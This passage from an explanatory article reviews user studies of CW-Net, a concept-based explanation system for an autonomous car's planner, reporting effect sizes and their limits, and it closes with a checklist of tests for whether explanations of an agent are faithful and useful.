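The track tests involved few people, so the researchers also ran online studies. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) reported one with 120 people in an early version of the paper. After seeing the three events, participants rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. Average agreement was 3.37 among people who had seen CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who had seen a generic explanation. This shows that CW-Net's explanations changed people's minds, but a persuasive false explanation could have done the same.

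The published paper reports studies that also asked for predictions. In one, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched replays of the three events. They chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, both before and after seeing the explanation. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved their account of the reason, either by choosing the correct one or by having a more appropriate level of confidence. People whose accounts improved also tended to make better predictions. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same event and questions twice.

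The largest study in the published paper analysed answers from 51 people who saw CW-Net's concepts and a control group of 48 who saw the car's speed and steering. Everyone watched 12 clips from public roads in Las Vegas, half of which showed surprising behaviour, such as the car braking for no visible reason. After each clip, the screen went black and participants answered six questions with two options each. Four were about what the car had detected, one about why it acted as it did, and one about what it would do in a different situation.

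The table shows the effect of the explanations as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

| Question | Surprising clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car detect? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why did it do that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three improvements were statistically significant in the surprising clips. The first is the least impressive, because CW-Net displays its concepts on the screen and participants could read much of the answer there. The improvement in prediction is more valuable. Its effect size of 0.61 means that, if scores are normally distributed, the average person with explanations did better than about 73% of those without them. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 1.01, so the true effect could be small or large.

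In ordinary driving, people who saw explanations did noticeably worse at saying why the car acted as it did. The reported effect and group sizes imply a p-value of about 0.012, which would be significant on its own but misses the threshold of about 0.008 after correcting for six comparisons. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations do no harm in ordinary driving, since none of the effects there was significant after correction. However, the study doesn't rule out that the concepts confuse people when nothing unusual is happening, which is most of the time.

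For safety, a person drove the car in the Las Vegas clips while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers selected moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's behaviour on the track. Participants therefore judged clips of realistic traffic in which the planner was not in control.

Together, the studies are good evidence that explanations can help people predict an agent's behaviour, especially when it does something surprising. They are much weaker evidence that the explanations describe how the agent chooses its actions, because people can predict correctly from a simple rule that matches its behaviour, whether or not the network uses that rule.

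None of the studies measured accidents. The online participants didn't have to drive or take over from the car, so the results don't show whether they would have reacted in time. On the track, the driver became more careful around cyclists, but this was one change in behaviour under controlled conditions. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's website calls CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and a display that takes attention away from the road could cause an accident.

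### A checklist

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Randomise the agent's weights layer by layer and recompute the explanation | The explanation doesn't depend on what the agent learned |
| Draw insertion curves with at least two kinds of covering, and include a random ranking | The highlighted features don't matter to the agent, or matter only with one kind of covering |
| Measure agreement on new runs, separately for each action and at flip points | The surrogate matches common decisions but misses rare ones |
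| Let the surrogate act by itself and compare its path with the agent's | Small errors compound, so the surrogate can't forecast a whole run |
| Change the supposed cause in the environment and run the agent again | The stated reason isn't what made the agent act |
| Compare concept names or prototype matches with what people see in the same scenes | The label or picture means something different to the network than to the user |
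| Ask people to predict the agent's successes and failures, with a control group that sees a placebo explanation | The explanation is convincing but doesn't help people anticipate the agent |
| Have people supervise the agent in a simulator, and record their reaction times and any crashes | The explanation distracts people or arrives too late for them to act |
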